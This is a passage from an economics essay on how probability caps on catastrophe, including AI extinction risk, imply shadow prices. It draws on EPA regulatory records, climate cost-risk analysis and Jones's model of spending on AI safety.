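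The same cap can imply different prices in different fields. Suppose a government sets separate caps of 0.1% for AI and for research on dangerous viruses. AI follows the original worked example, so its benefit under the cap is 10 and its shadow price is 5,000. Virus research has the same benefit curve scaled down to a tenth, so its benefit is 1 and its shadow price is 500.

Loosening the AI cap by 0.00001 adds about 0.05 to the total benefit, and tightening the virus cap by 0.0001 takes away about the same amount. Doing both therefore keeps the benefit about the same and lowers the total chance of catastrophe by 0.00009. The government can keep making this trade until the two shadow prices are equal, at around 4,590. By then the AI risk is about 0.119% and the virus risk about 0.001%, so the total risk has fallen from 0.2% to 0.12%, and the total benefit is still 11.

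*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* recommends multipliers particularly for dividing a limited resource among independent activities, and the total risk that a society will tolerate is such a resource. The trade assumes that the two catastrophes are equally bad. If the AI catastrophe is extinction and the virus catastrophe is a million deaths, a unit of AI risk should have a much higher price. The trade also assumes that benefits from AI can make up for lost benefits from virus research, but they may not help a patient who needed a vaccine.

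### Caps that no option can meet

Suppose the regulator can't halt the program because developers abroad would continue it, so the safest option is to go slow, which carries a 0.1% risk. If the cap is 0.01%, every option breaks it. Any penalty above 816, even a billion, makes the regulator go slow, because there is no safer option. No finite price matches the cap, and an algorithm like the one that steered the simulated robot would keep raising its price forever.

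A single country could find Russell's cap of one in 100 million per year impossible to meet. Even if it halted its own AI development, the annual risk would stay above the cap if even a small part of the risk he sees in current AI systems remained. The cap would then not help the country choose among its remaining options, but a penalty would still rank them.

If halting is free of risk and the options are halt, slow and fast, any penalty above 60,000 leads the regulator to halt, which meets a cap of zero. But in the original worked example, the shadow price is about 158 / √p*, which grows without limit as the cap approaches zero. The first few uses of AI there are so valuable relative to their risk that no finite penalty would stop all of them.

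### New information

A price also depends on what people know. Suppose a developer wants to launch a system worth 100 under a cap of 1%. The system has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of having a flaw that would bring a 9% risk of catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.9%, so the developer can launch and the shadow price is zero. Then a test finds the flaw. The risk is now 9%, so the developer can't launch under the cap, and the matching penalty rises to at least 100 / 0.09 ≈ 1,111.

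The developer might prefer not to run the test. Without it, the launch goes ahead and brings 100. With it, the launch goes ahead only 90% of the time, for an expected benefit of 90. Even a free test costs the developer 10. (Russell's rule that developers must first prove their systems safe would remove some of this temptation.)

A penalty of 5,000 leads to the same launch decisions before and after the test as the cap does. But the penalty makes the test worth running, because launching without the test scores 100 − 0.009 × 5,000 = 55 and testing first scores 90.

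Operations researchers argued for years in *Management Science* about whether information can have negative value under a chance constraint, which is a cap on probability. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gave an example in which it does, and in which perfect information is worth even less than a sample. *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (Jagannathan, 1985) valued samples with a utility function, and information no longer had negative value. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (LaValle, 1987) objected that the utility problem is not equivalent to the chance-constrained one and so doesn't refute Blau.

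Jagannathan, in *Response*, gave a counterexample to LaValle's claim that the utility function had to be linear in one of its terms. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information in a capped problem.

The launch example supports LaValle on the narrow point, since a penalty and a cap can lead to the same decision on every launch but different decisions about the test. The more practical problem for anyone pricing a cap is that each new safety result can change the price. Even good news can raise it, as happened in the original worked example when the risk of each use halved.

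## Recovering hidden prices from past rules

Economists have recovered hidden prices from real environmental rules, even though such prices change whenever the options or the evidence change. One method is to find the price that best predicts a long record of a regulator's decisions. Another is to start with a single stated target and adjust the penalty in a computer model until the model's best policy just meets it.

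### Inferring a price from decisions

*When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) studied how the EPA regulated cancer-causing substances between 1975 and 1990. The data cover 39 products containing asbestos, 245 uses of pesticides on food crops and 40 sources of air pollution. For most of the asbestos products, the EPA had estimated the cost of a ban and how many cancer cases it would avoid. The table shows six of these products, with costs in 1989 dollars.

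| Product | Cost of a ban | Cancer cases avoided | Cost per case | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum brake linings (aftermarket) | $13.9 million | 136 | $0.1 million | Yes |
| Sheet gaskets | $85.7 million | 2.0 | $42.9 million | Yes |
| Asbestos packing | $0.5 million | 0.01 | $43.0 million | No |
| Asbestos-cement shingles | $31.7 million | 0.4 | $77.0 million | Yes |
| Automatic transmission components | $0.2 million | 0.0004 | $500 million | Yes |
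| Asbestos diaphragms | $2.3 billion | 0.2 | $10.8 billion | No |

The EPA mostly banned products when a ban was cheap for each case avoided, but no cutoff fits every decision. It banned shingles at $77 million per case and left packing alone at $43 million. Van Houtven and Cropper therefore used a probit model, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no decision. In the model, the EPA bans a product if

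aM + bC + u > 0.

M is the number of cancer cases the ban avoids, and C is the ban's cost in millions of dollars. The coefficient b is negative because a higher cost makes a ban less likely. The random term u stands for everything else that affects the decision, such as politics.

Leaving out u, the EPA is undecided when aM = −bC, or when the cost per case avoided, C/M, equals −a/b. This ratio is the implied price. With the fitted values, each case avoided adds 4.85 (a) to the score and each $1 million of cost subtracts 0.099 (−b), so the implied price is about $49 million per case. Dividing the score by −b gives (−a/b)M − C, which is the price times the cases avoided, minus the cost. A penalty of λ on the chance of catastrophe works the same way.

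The model predicted 87% of the asbestos decisions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval for the price runs from $37 million to $61 million. Studies of the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs imply a value of only about $5 million per life. Unlike those workers, people exposed to asbestos often have no choice, but Van Houtven and Cropper doubt that this difference is worth another $44 million.

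The $49 million price depends on the EPA's risk estimates and could be higher. The EPA discounted future costs but not cancer cases, many of which would have occurred decades later. If every case came ten years later, discounting the cases at 3% a year would raise the price to $65 million. The EPA also assumed that substitutes for asbestos were harmless, and many people think its methods exaggerate risks. For either reason, the ban may avoid fewer cases than the EPA estimated, and if it avoids half as many, the price per case doubles.

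A federal appeals court later overturned the asbestos ban. In effect, it objected to the ban's implied price, ruling that the EPA had ignored the timing of the cases and the dangers of the substitutes, and had given too little weight to costs.

This dependence on risk estimates would be a much bigger problem for AI, where forecasts of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude. A price calculated from a regulator's own forecast reflects how much the regulator expected its decision to reduce the risk. Someone with a forecast 100 times lower would calculate a price 100 times higher from the same decision.

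### Pesticides and the question of a hidden cap

Banning a pesticide can also protect fish and prevent miscarriages. If the model left out these benefits, the estimated price of a cancer case would include their value and be too high, so Van Houtven and Cropper accounted for them separately. They estimated a price of about $52 million per case among workers who apply pesticides. This is close to the asbestos figure but much less certain, with a standard error of $30 million.

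For people who eat food with pesticide residues, the price was below $100,000. The EPA may have cared less about them because their individual risks were far lower, with a median lifetime cancer risk of one in 100 million, compared with one in 1,000 for the workers. Regulators may also have doubted their own numbers. The EPA estimated that macadamia nuts sprayed with the fungicide benomyl caused 200 cancer cases a year, assuming the nuts carried as much of it as the law allowed, but most of the residue disappears before anyone eats them. If officials privately discounted such estimates, the true price they put on a case was higher than the model's estimate.

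Van Houtven and Cropper also tested whether the EPA was using a cap. In this version of the model, the EPA bans a pesticide regardless of cost if anyone's risk is above a certain level, and weighs costs against benefits only below that level. This version fitted slightly better, but the improvement just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (the test statistic was 7.80, and 7.82 was required). It is hard to tell from 245 decisions whether a regulator had a cap or only a high price.

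### Air pollutants and the 1987 court ruling

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to set limits on toxic air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety" and without considering costs. The EPA seems to have considered costs anyway. Van Houtven and Cropper fitted a similar model to all 40 sources and found that costs affected the limits, with an implied price of $153 million per cancer case.

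That figure combines the periods before and after a 1987 ruling, in which a federal appeals court held that the EPA had improperly considered costs and could do so only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Before the ruling, the price was about $15 million. Afterward, it stayed at about $15 million where the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk was below one in 10,000, but rose to over $200 million where the risk was higher.

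Even this last number is too precise, because it comes from dividing by a cost coefficient that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If costs had no effect on the decisions, no finite price would describe them. In a 1994 article for the research institute Resources for the Future, Van Houtven and Cropper call the price infinite and write that, after the ruling, the EPA always regulated sources above the one-in-10,000 line.

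But the data in their 1996 paper include four sources of radioactive pollution that were above that line and that the EPA left as they were in 1989. At Department of Energy facilities, where the highest individual risk was two in 10,000, a stricter limit would have cost about $200,000 and avoided 0.03 cancer cases each year. That is roughly $7 million per case, less than the EPA had been willing to pay before the ruling. "Infinite" is therefore too strong, though the court clearly changed how the EPA treated costs.

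The wording of a law is a poor guide to the price implied by decisions made under it. Under the two laws that required the EPA to weigh costs against benefits, the price was over $45 million. Under the law that required it to ignore costs, the price was a third of that before a lawsuit. A regulator with a strict cap on AI risk might also apply it loosely, in which case its decisions would imply a lower price than the cap does.

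In the Resources for the Future article, Van Houtven and Cropper stress that they had no access to the EPA's reasoning and can say only that its decisions fit the pattern. To find even that, they needed dozens of similar decisions with official estimates of costs and risks. Nobody has a record like that for AI catastrophe, but there are stated caps on its probability, and one such cap is enough for calibration.

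### Calibrating a penalty to a target

Climate economists also work with a probability cap. In 2011, the countries negotiating under the UN climate convention referred to emissions paths with a "likely" chance of keeping global warming below 2°C, and climate scientists conventionally use "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Read this way, the target caps the chance of exceeding 2°C at 34%. Nobody knows exactly how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, so no policy can guarantee the limit and the target needs a probability.

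Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, turned this target into a penalty. They used a method called cost-risk analysis and a model that combines the world economy, its energy supply and the climate. The steps are:

1. Choose a risk function R, which is zero below 2°C and positive above it.
2. Drop the cap. For a trial penalty β, let the model find the policy with the highest expected value of U − βR, added up over time, where U is the utility people get from consumption. As usual in climate economics, the model gives later years less weight.
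3. Check how likely this policy is to keep warming below 2°C.
4. Adjust β until that probability is 66%, much as the algorithm for the simulated robot adjusted the price of a crash.
5. Keep this β fixed and use it for questions that a cap handles badly, such as what to do after new information arrives.

The calibration assumes that nobody will learn more about the climate, because the negotiators probably didn't consider future discoveries when they set the target. Once β is fixed, the model can include learning. Free information then never has a negative value, whereas under a cap it can. Neubersch and colleagues estimate that learning the climate's true sensitivity in 2015 instead of 2075 would have been worth up to a third of the cost of cutting emissions.

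The penalty and the cap should lead to the same policy before anyone learns anything new. Held (2020) proves this in *Cost Risk Analysis* under simplifying assumptions, mainly that temperature depends only on total past emissions. In the model that Neubersch and colleagues used, the match was close but imperfect, with emissions cuts costing the equivalent of 1.3% of consumption under the cap and 1.5% under the penalty. Unlike the cap, the penalty still rewards lower temperatures after warming has passed 2°C.

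Calibration fixes the penalty only near the target. Held, Neubersch and Roth (2020), in *Evaluating Delayed Climate Policy by Cost-Risk Analysis*, tried four risk functions, from one that rises linearly above 2°C to one based on the fourth power of temperature. After calibration, all four led to the same total emissions of about 690 billion tons of carbon. But if the world does nothing until 2050 and misses the target badly, the loss is equivalent to 7.25% of consumption with the linear function and 9.22% with the fourth-power function. Two people can therefore agree on a target and still disagree a lot about how bad it is to miss it by a wide margin.

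### When a penalty leads to giving up

The simplest penalty would apply to the probability of exceeding 2°C alone, just as λ applies to the probability of catastrophe. An earlier version of cost-risk analysis used this penalty, but Neubersch and colleagues warn that it can produce a perverse result after new information arrives.

Suppose scientists discover that the climate is more sensitive than they had hoped, so keeping warming below 2°C would now cost 120. The table compares a flat penalty of 100 for exceeding the limit with a penalty of 100 per degree of overshoot.

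| Policy | Overshoot | Cost of cutting emissions | Total loss with a flat penalty | Total loss with a growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the limit | 0°C | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Just miss it | 0.1°C | 90 | 190 | 100 |
| No restraint | 3°C | 0 | 100 | 300 |

With the flat penalty, the best policy is not to cut emissions at all. Meeting the limit costs more than the penalty, and warming beyond the limit doesn't increase it. With the growing penalty, the best policy is to miss the limit by a tenth of a degree.

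Neubersch and colleagues rule out the first kind of result with their Axiom of Sacrifice Inhibition. If the world has already emitted slightly more than its ideal total, the new goal should be higher by that amount and no more. To satisfy this axiom in general, the penalty must rise with the overshoot at a constant or increasing rate. They choose a constant rate because it is the mildest option that works. This changes the price from a charge per unit of probability (λ) to a charge per degree of overshoot in each year (β).

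The growing penalty seems to prevent the model from giving up on emissions cuts once the target is missed. When Held and colleagues delayed climate policy beyond 2020 in their model, the 2°C target was out of reach, and the best response was still to cut emissions as fast as the model allowed.

Giving up after missing a target can be rational. Held points out that if 2°C were a natural threshold beyond which some part of the climate system was destroyed, there might be no reason to keep cutting emissions after crossing it. But most supporters of the target treat it as a precaution, more like a speed limit, so going slightly over it wouldn't justify abandoning the cuts.

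### Extinction and mass death

Extinction is a threshold of this kind. Once everybody is dead, the outcome can't get any worse, so a growing penalty would have nothing more to discourage and the flat penalty fits. Held similarly suggests that the penalty for warming should stop growing at some very high temperature, because nobody would care whether a planet as hot as Venus warmed by one more degree.

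The probability of extinction comes in degrees, and under a penalty of λ, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 1% to zero. A country that has missed its cap therefore still has a reason to make AI safer. In the climate example, by contrast, scientists had learned how sensitive the climate was, so each policy was certain either to meet the limit or to exceed it, and a partial effort received no credit.

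A regulator can still abandon restraint under a penalty on extinction. Take the earlier regulator who could halt an AI program, go slow or go fast, and who went slow under a cap of 1%. Suppose the regulator replaces the cap with a penalty of 1,000, which leads to the same choice, and then new tests show that going slow carries the same 5% risk as going fast. The scores are now:

halt: 0
slow: 60 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 10
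fast: 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

So bad news about safety makes the regulator speed up. Both the cap and any penalty above 2,000 would have required it to halt.

This response is partly reasonable, because there is no point in giving up benefits to go slow if going slow no longer makes anyone safer. Supporters of the cap would object to going ahead at all with a 5% chance of extinction. A penalty that grows with the severity of the outcome can't justify that objection, because both options risk the same outcome, so supporters need a higher shadow price instead.

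They could also make the penalty grow faster than the probability, so that a 5% risk counts as more than five times as bad as a 1% risk. But the rule would no longer be based on expected value, and it would lose the guarantee that free information never does harm. That guarantee was one of the main reasons to replace the cap with a penalty.

Mass death is more like warming. Suppose a cap covers any AI disaster that kills at least a million people, and the matching flat penalty is 5,000. If an engineered pandemic is already certain to kill 1.2 million, the penalty gives a government no reason to hold the number down, because 1.2 million deaths and 100 million deaths both cost 5,000. With a penalty of 5,000 for each million deaths above the first million, the smaller disaster would cost 1,000 and the larger one 495,000. (The government would have to recalibrate the rate so that its policy still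 met the cap.)

The climate version of this remedy counts no harm below 2°C, and a direct copy would count the first million deaths as no loss, which is hard to defend. A government could fix this by counting every death in its objective at the value of a statistical life, then calibrating the growing penalty on top of that.

A cap that covers both mass death and extinction is harder to price. Its penalty would need to grow with the number of deaths and then probably jump at extinction, to account for everyone who would have been born later. One cap can't determine both how fast the penalty grows and how far it jumps. This is another reason to set separate caps for separate types of catastrophe, as Russell proposes.

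### How much of the price can known damages explain?

A calibrated penalty reflects everything people fear about missing a target, including harms that economists can already estimate. In a 2026 study, Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz separated out the harms they could estimate and found that these explained 58% of the risk captured by a target of 2°C with 65% probability (University of Hamburg, *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making*, 2026).

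In the doctoral thesis *Beyond Cost-risk Analysis*, Avakumović (2025) first calibrates β in a model without climate damage, then adds damage to agriculture, health and worker productivity. Together, these damages reduce world output by about 3.7% at 2°C and 7.9% at 3°C. Because these losses already discourage emissions, a smaller penalty is enough to meet the target. Avakumović multiplies β by a weight k and lowers k until the modelled chance of staying below 2°C is again 65%. This happens at k = 0.42, which means the known damages have replaced 58% of the penalty.

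The 58% is a share of the penalty's weight, and emissions don't change in proportion to that weight. Even a small remaining weight can reduce emissions substantially. Lowering k from 1 to 0.3 raised total emissions by just over 100 billion tons of carbon, but lowering it from 0.3 to zero raised them by more than 200 billion.

The figure is also sensitive to the choice of damage curve. Avakumović calculated a curve that would meet the target with no extra penalty, with losses of 3.6% of output at 2°C and 8.1% at 3°C. It is nearly the same as the curve that explained only 58%, but somewhat steeper. The steepness matters because the model compares the cost of each further cut with the damage it avoids. A third curve, from earlier research by Howard and Sterner, has losses of about 4% at 2°C and 9% at 3°C. With that curve, the model cuts emissions by more than the target requires, so the target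 doesn't bind and implies no extra penalty.

Avakumović suggests that the approach could work outside climate policy, wherever a precautionary limit exists and estimates of harm are improving. For an AI cap, if the counted losses occur only when the catastrophe does, the explained share simplifies to the counted loss divided by the total implied loss.

In the example of the company that deploys AI in a fraction of its uses, a cap of 0.001 implied a total loss of 5,000. Suppose analysts add up the catastrophe's estimable harms, such as deaths and lost output, and get 2,900, which accounts for 58% of the total. The remaining 2,100 is the shadow price, or residue. The table applies the same 2,900 estimate to other caps.

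| Cap | Total implied loss | Explained share | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,900 (cap doesn't bind) | 100% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 58% | 2,100 |
| 0.0001 | about 15,800 | 18% | about 12,900 |
| 0.000001 | about 158,000 | 2% | about 155,000 |

Even without a cap, the known harms are enough to keep the company's risk at about 0.003, which is already below a cap of 0.01. Howard and Sterner's curve did much the same for the climate. But the known harms explain almost none of the price implied by a cap of one in a million.

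The residue could stand for the loss of future generations, for harms that nobody has modeled, or for a general distrust of the estimates. Its size does not show whether any of these justifies it. Errors in the estimated benefits of AI also change the residue, because the total is calculated from the benefits that the cap makes the company give up. If the true benefits were half as large, the total implied by a cap of 0.001 would fall from 5,000 to 2,500. The known harms of 2,900 would then more than justify the cap, leaving no residue.

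## Pricing a cap by the cost of safety work

The company in these examples could meet its cap only by deploying less AI. A country could also deploy AI and pay for safety work until the risk was low enough, which would give the cap a price in dollars. If the last billion dollars of safety work saves very few lives in expectation, anyone who insists on spending it must value each of those lives very highly.

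The Stanford economist Charles Jones provides a model for this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life (VSL) and works out how much the country should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The model can also be run in reverse to find how much a life would have to be worth to justify the spending that a cap requires.

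### Jones's model

People in the model live through a dangerous decade, with a single chance of extinction at the end of it. Each person has an income of y, spends x of it on safety work and consumes the rest, c. They choose x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u(c) is the utility they get from consumption during the decade, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β discounts that value because it comes later. The model takes AI development as given, unlike Jones's 2024 model of how much risk to accept in exchange for faster growth. It also leaves out future generations at first.

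The chance of extinction falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Without any safety work, the risk is δ₀, which Jones sets at 1%. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, which Jones sets at 0.5, so half a percentage point remains however much people spend. N is the number of people, which Jones sets to 1 for convenience, and α measures how well the spending works. To choose α, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which gives αN = 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.93 for a ten-year period.

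People should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much as it gains them. This is the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the utility a person loses by consuming slightly less. The right side is the resulting fall in risk multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones sets income to 1 and assumes that the utility of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c², so someone who halves their consumption values each further dollar four times as much. The condition becomes

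1/(1 − x)² = αNφδ₀e^(−αNx) × βV.

The last number needed is V. Average consumption in the US is about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left at the end of the decade, which lowers the figure to 135. Discounting at 1% a year lowers it further, to about 122.

With these numbers, both sides equal about 1.41 when x is 0.158, so the optimal amount to spend on safety work is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That spending removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction.

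### Running the model backwards

Suppose a government caps the chance of extinction over the decade at 0.6%. Half a percentage point can't be removed, so spending has to cut the other half point to 0.1. That means

e^(−αNx) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so x = ln 5 / 6.93 ≈ 0.232.

The cap therefore costs 23.2% of GDP a year. Putting this into the first-order condition gives

1/0.768² = 6.93 × 0.005 × 0.2 × βV, so βV ≈ 245.

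This is twice the 122 that corresponded to $10 million, so the cap implies a value of about $20 million per life.

The $20 million is the total implied loss per person, so if a government already values each life at $10 million, the shadow price is an additional $10 million. Here, any cap between the lowest risk people can reach and 1% has exactly one shadow price, because each extra dollar spent on safety work removes less risk and lowers people's utility by more than the one before.

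The table repeats the calculation for other caps.

| Cap on extinction over the decade | Spending, share of GDP per year | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 7.4% | $4.6 million |
| 0.67% | 15.8% | $10 million |
| 0.6% | 23.2% | $20 million |
| 0.55% | 33.2% | $53 million |
| 0.51% | 56.4% | $620 million |
| 0.501% | 89.7% | $110 billion |
| 0.5% or lower | Impossible | No finite value |

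The price rises for two reasons. At a cap of 0.51%, only a fiftieth of the removable risk is left, so an extra dollar removes only a fiftieth as much risk as the first dollar did. People have also given up more than half their consumption by then, which makes each dollar about five times as valuable to them. Together these effects raise the implied value from $2.4 million, which would justify spending the first dollar, to more than 260 times that amount.

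No value of life leads to a risk of 0.5% or less. People can't spend more than their whole income, and spending all of it on safety work for ten years would still leave a risk of 0.5005%.

### The same cap under different assumptions

Jones chose the numbers in the risk function as plausible starting points, since nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety work removes. The table changes one number at a time and keeps the cap at 0.6%.

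| Assumption | Value of a life implied by a 0.6% cap |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $20 million |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | $6 million |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | $470 million |
| Spending can remove up to 80% of all the risk | $4 million |
| Spending can remove only 20% of all the risk | None, because the risk stays above 0.8% |
| The risk without safety work is 0.5% | The cap doesn't bind |
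| The risk without safety work is 2% | None, because the risk stays above 1% |

So a government could adopt a 0.6% cap and find that it had agreed to an ordinary price, an enormous one or a demand it couldn't meet, depending on facts about AI safety that it didn't know. The most important of these is how much of the risk spending can't remove. At baseline, spending can remove up to half the risk, and no value of life justifies a cap of 0.5%. If spending can remove up to 80%, the same cap implies only about $5 million per life, less than US agencies already use.

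Russell's cap of one in 100 million a year allows a risk of about one in ten million over the decade. Even if spending could in principle remove all of the 1% risk, a country that spent its entire GDP on safety for ten years would reduce it only to about one in 100,000, which is still 100 times too high. In this model, no amount of safety work is enough to meet Russell's cap, so the country would have to stop AI development, an option the model leaves out.

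Jones runs 10 million simulations to account for the uncertainty. Each draws the risk at random from between 0% and 2%, the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million, and the other numbers from similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year but is zero in 33% of the simulations, either because the risk is tiny or because spending hardly reduces it. When Jones also counts one future generation the same size as the present one, the average rises to 18.4%.

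### Ten years of costs

The March 2025 text of the paper mixes two units, which makes safety work look about ten times cheaper than it should. When Jones sets the effectiveness of spending, he treats a year's GDP as a tenth of people's income, because the model's period lasts ten years. But he measures the value of a life in single years of consumption. As a result, ten years of spending enters the model as one year's cost.

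The model has people spend more on reducing risk than the reduction is worth. They spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total, to remove two thirds of the removable risk. Jones estimates that removing all of it is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP.

Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 contain the same results and allow another check. According to the slides, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Multiplying this cut of 0.25 percentage points by 122 years of consumption gives a benefit of about 0.3 years of consumption, less than a third of the cost.

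Correcting the first-order condition multiplies its left side by ten, which raises every implied value in the two tables tenfold. A cap of 0.67% then implies about $100 million per life, a cap of 0.6% implies $200 million, and a cap of 0.51% implies $6.2 billion. Spending is worthwhile only if a life is worth at least $24 million, so at $10 million per life the best response to a 1% risk is to spend nothing.

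This doesn't sink Jones's case for spending more, because his 1% is a cautious figure. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk over the decade is 5%, the corrected model calls for 8.3% of GDP a year at a VSL of $10 million. (The researchers were not asked about a single decade, so 5% may be too high for this purpose.)

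The rough calculation in Jones's introduction also avoids the mistake. If a life is valued at $10 million, people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5% to 10% of income a year. This figure doesn't account for how much of the risk the money would remove.

Jones's practical advice is more modest than the 15.8% figure. Gilson (2026) reports that he favors spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and considers the right number "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

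### Other prices for extinction

The simplest way to value extinction is to multiply the VSL by the number of people. At $10 million each, the 340 million people in the US come to $3.4 quadrillion, and the world's 8.2 billion come to $82 quadrillion. The world figure applies an American VSL to everyone. The usual method would give a lower total, because people in poorer countries have less to spend on safety and therefore a lower VSL.

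*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) discusses a much lower estimate. This law article covers lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that a few people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Richard Posner, a US federal judge, had earlier tried to work out whether a similar machine on Long Island was worth the risk. He valued each life at $50,000, multiplied by six billion people, and doubled the result as a crude allowance for future lives, which gave $600 trillion.

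Posner knew that studies of dangerous jobs implied a value of about $5 million per life, but he argued that the value people put on avoiding a risk is not proportional to its size. Someone might refuse any sum to accept a one-in-two chance of death, yet want nothing to accept a minuscule one. For a disaster with a chance of one in ten million a year, he thought $50,000 per life was about right.

Johnson replies that a death is just as bad whether it was likely or unlikely. If people ignore tiny risks, he argues, they are being irrational, and cost-benefit analysis is supposed to protect decisions from that mistake. At $5 million per life, he values six billion lives at $30 quadrillion.

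I think Johnson's objection succeeds, and a small calculation shows why.

 

At $5 million per life, a one-in-10,000 risk of death costs a person $500. If we split that risk into a thousand separate risks of one in ten million and price each at $50,000 per life, each costs half a cent, for a total of $5. Under Posner's approach, a society could therefore assign a low cost to almost any danger by dividing it into small enough risks.

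The value assigned to the lives at risk determines whether the Long Island machine passes a cost-benefit test. Using $50,000 per life, Posner calculated that the machine would have a net loss of $100 million. Johnson lowered the value to $35,000 per life and slightly increased the research benefits, which produced a net gain of $1.1 billion. If the disaster is instead valued at $30 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it over ten years has an expected cost of $30 billion, far more than any benefit Posner considered.

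Governments' actual spending suggests that they behave more like Posner than like Johnson. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, looks at the money the US spends on protecting the Earth from asteroids. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending halved the risk of an asteroid fatal to the US or a substantial part of it, which lowered the risk over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. Dividing the cost by the expected American lives saved gives

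$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million per life.

Jones's equivalent figure is $7.5 million. Chevalier's estimate counts an asteroid big enough to destroy one city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Counting only the larger asteroids raises the value to about $1.2 million, which is still low. She also points out that in a 2023 survey only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defense by NASA, so the low spending doesn't seem to reflect public opposition.

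The table puts these values next to the ones implied by caps in Jones's model, using the corrected figures for the caps.

| Basis | Value of a life | Total for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Posner, for tiny risks | $50,000 | $0.4 quadrillion |
| US asteroid defense | $0.75 million | $6 quadrillion |
| Johnson, from wages | $5 million | $41 quadrillion |
| US agencies | $10 million | $82 quadrillion |
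| Cap of 0.6% | $200 million | $1,600 quadrillion |
| Cap of 0.51% | $6.2 billion | $51,000 quadrillion |

Both caps imply a far higher shadow price of catastrophe than any of the other values. Someone defending the caps on cost-benefit grounds would have to argue that extinction is much worse than the sum of the deaths, or that safety work costs much less than Jones assumes.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department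 of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

Solving Shulman and Thornley's calculation for the value of a life shows that the measures pay for themselves if a life is worth about $4.3 million. In Jones's corrected model, no spending is worthwhile unless a life is worth at least $24 million. Most of the disagreement comes from the cost of reducing risk. Shulman and Thornley put it at $4 trillion per percentage point, whereas in Jones's model it starts at almost $90 trillion.

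Neither figure rests on much evidence about AI. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 points mainly as a reduction that should be easy to achieve, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of their budget. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, where vaccines, protective equipment and pathogen detection are well understood. AI safety work may be just as cheap per unit of risk reduction, but their calculation doesn't establish that.

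### From one person's risk to everyone's

All of these comparisons use a VSL that economists measured on small personal risks. Finkel and Johnson (2018), in *The Limits of Self-Interest*, point out that regulators apply this VSL to much larger decisions. A typical study involves someone paying about $50 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk to their own life. Government rules can cost billions of dollars and save as many as 10,000 lives, so the two situations can differ in scale by a factor of a billion.

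They also differ in kind, because the first is a private purchase and the second is a collective decision about other people's lives. Finkel and Johnson therefore asked 744 Americans directly about the collective decision. Some respondents considered a national rule that would save 1,000 lives, either by removing a carcinogen from drinking water or by preventing car crashes. They used a slider to mark the highest cost at which the rule was clearly a bargain, then the cost at which they would definitely oppose it. Other respondents started with a rule costing $1 billion and chose how many lives it would have to save.

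Finkel and Johnson estimated each person's value for a life as the geometric mean of their two limits. The average across respondents was between $5.5 million and $31.5 million, depending on how extreme answers were treated. US agencies were using about $9 million at the time. Respondents may have given higher values because they cared about strangers or liked the idea of a shared national effort, and Finkel and Johnson think a government should take these motives into account.

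If I care about your overall welfare, and not only your safety, I should also care about the money you lose to pay for the rule. In that case, adding my concern for your safety to your own, without subtracting my concern for that loss, overstates the benefit through double counting. The survey can't distinguish concern for others' overall welfare from concern for their safety alone. It also showed respondents the rule's cost per person but didn't hold them to a budget.

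Even the top of this range is lower than the caps imply. At $31.5 million per life, people in Jones's corrected model would spend about 3% of GDP a year and accept a risk of 0.9%. Extinction would also kill about eight million times as many people as a rule that saves 1,000 lives would protect, so the survey doesn't cover most of the difference in scale.

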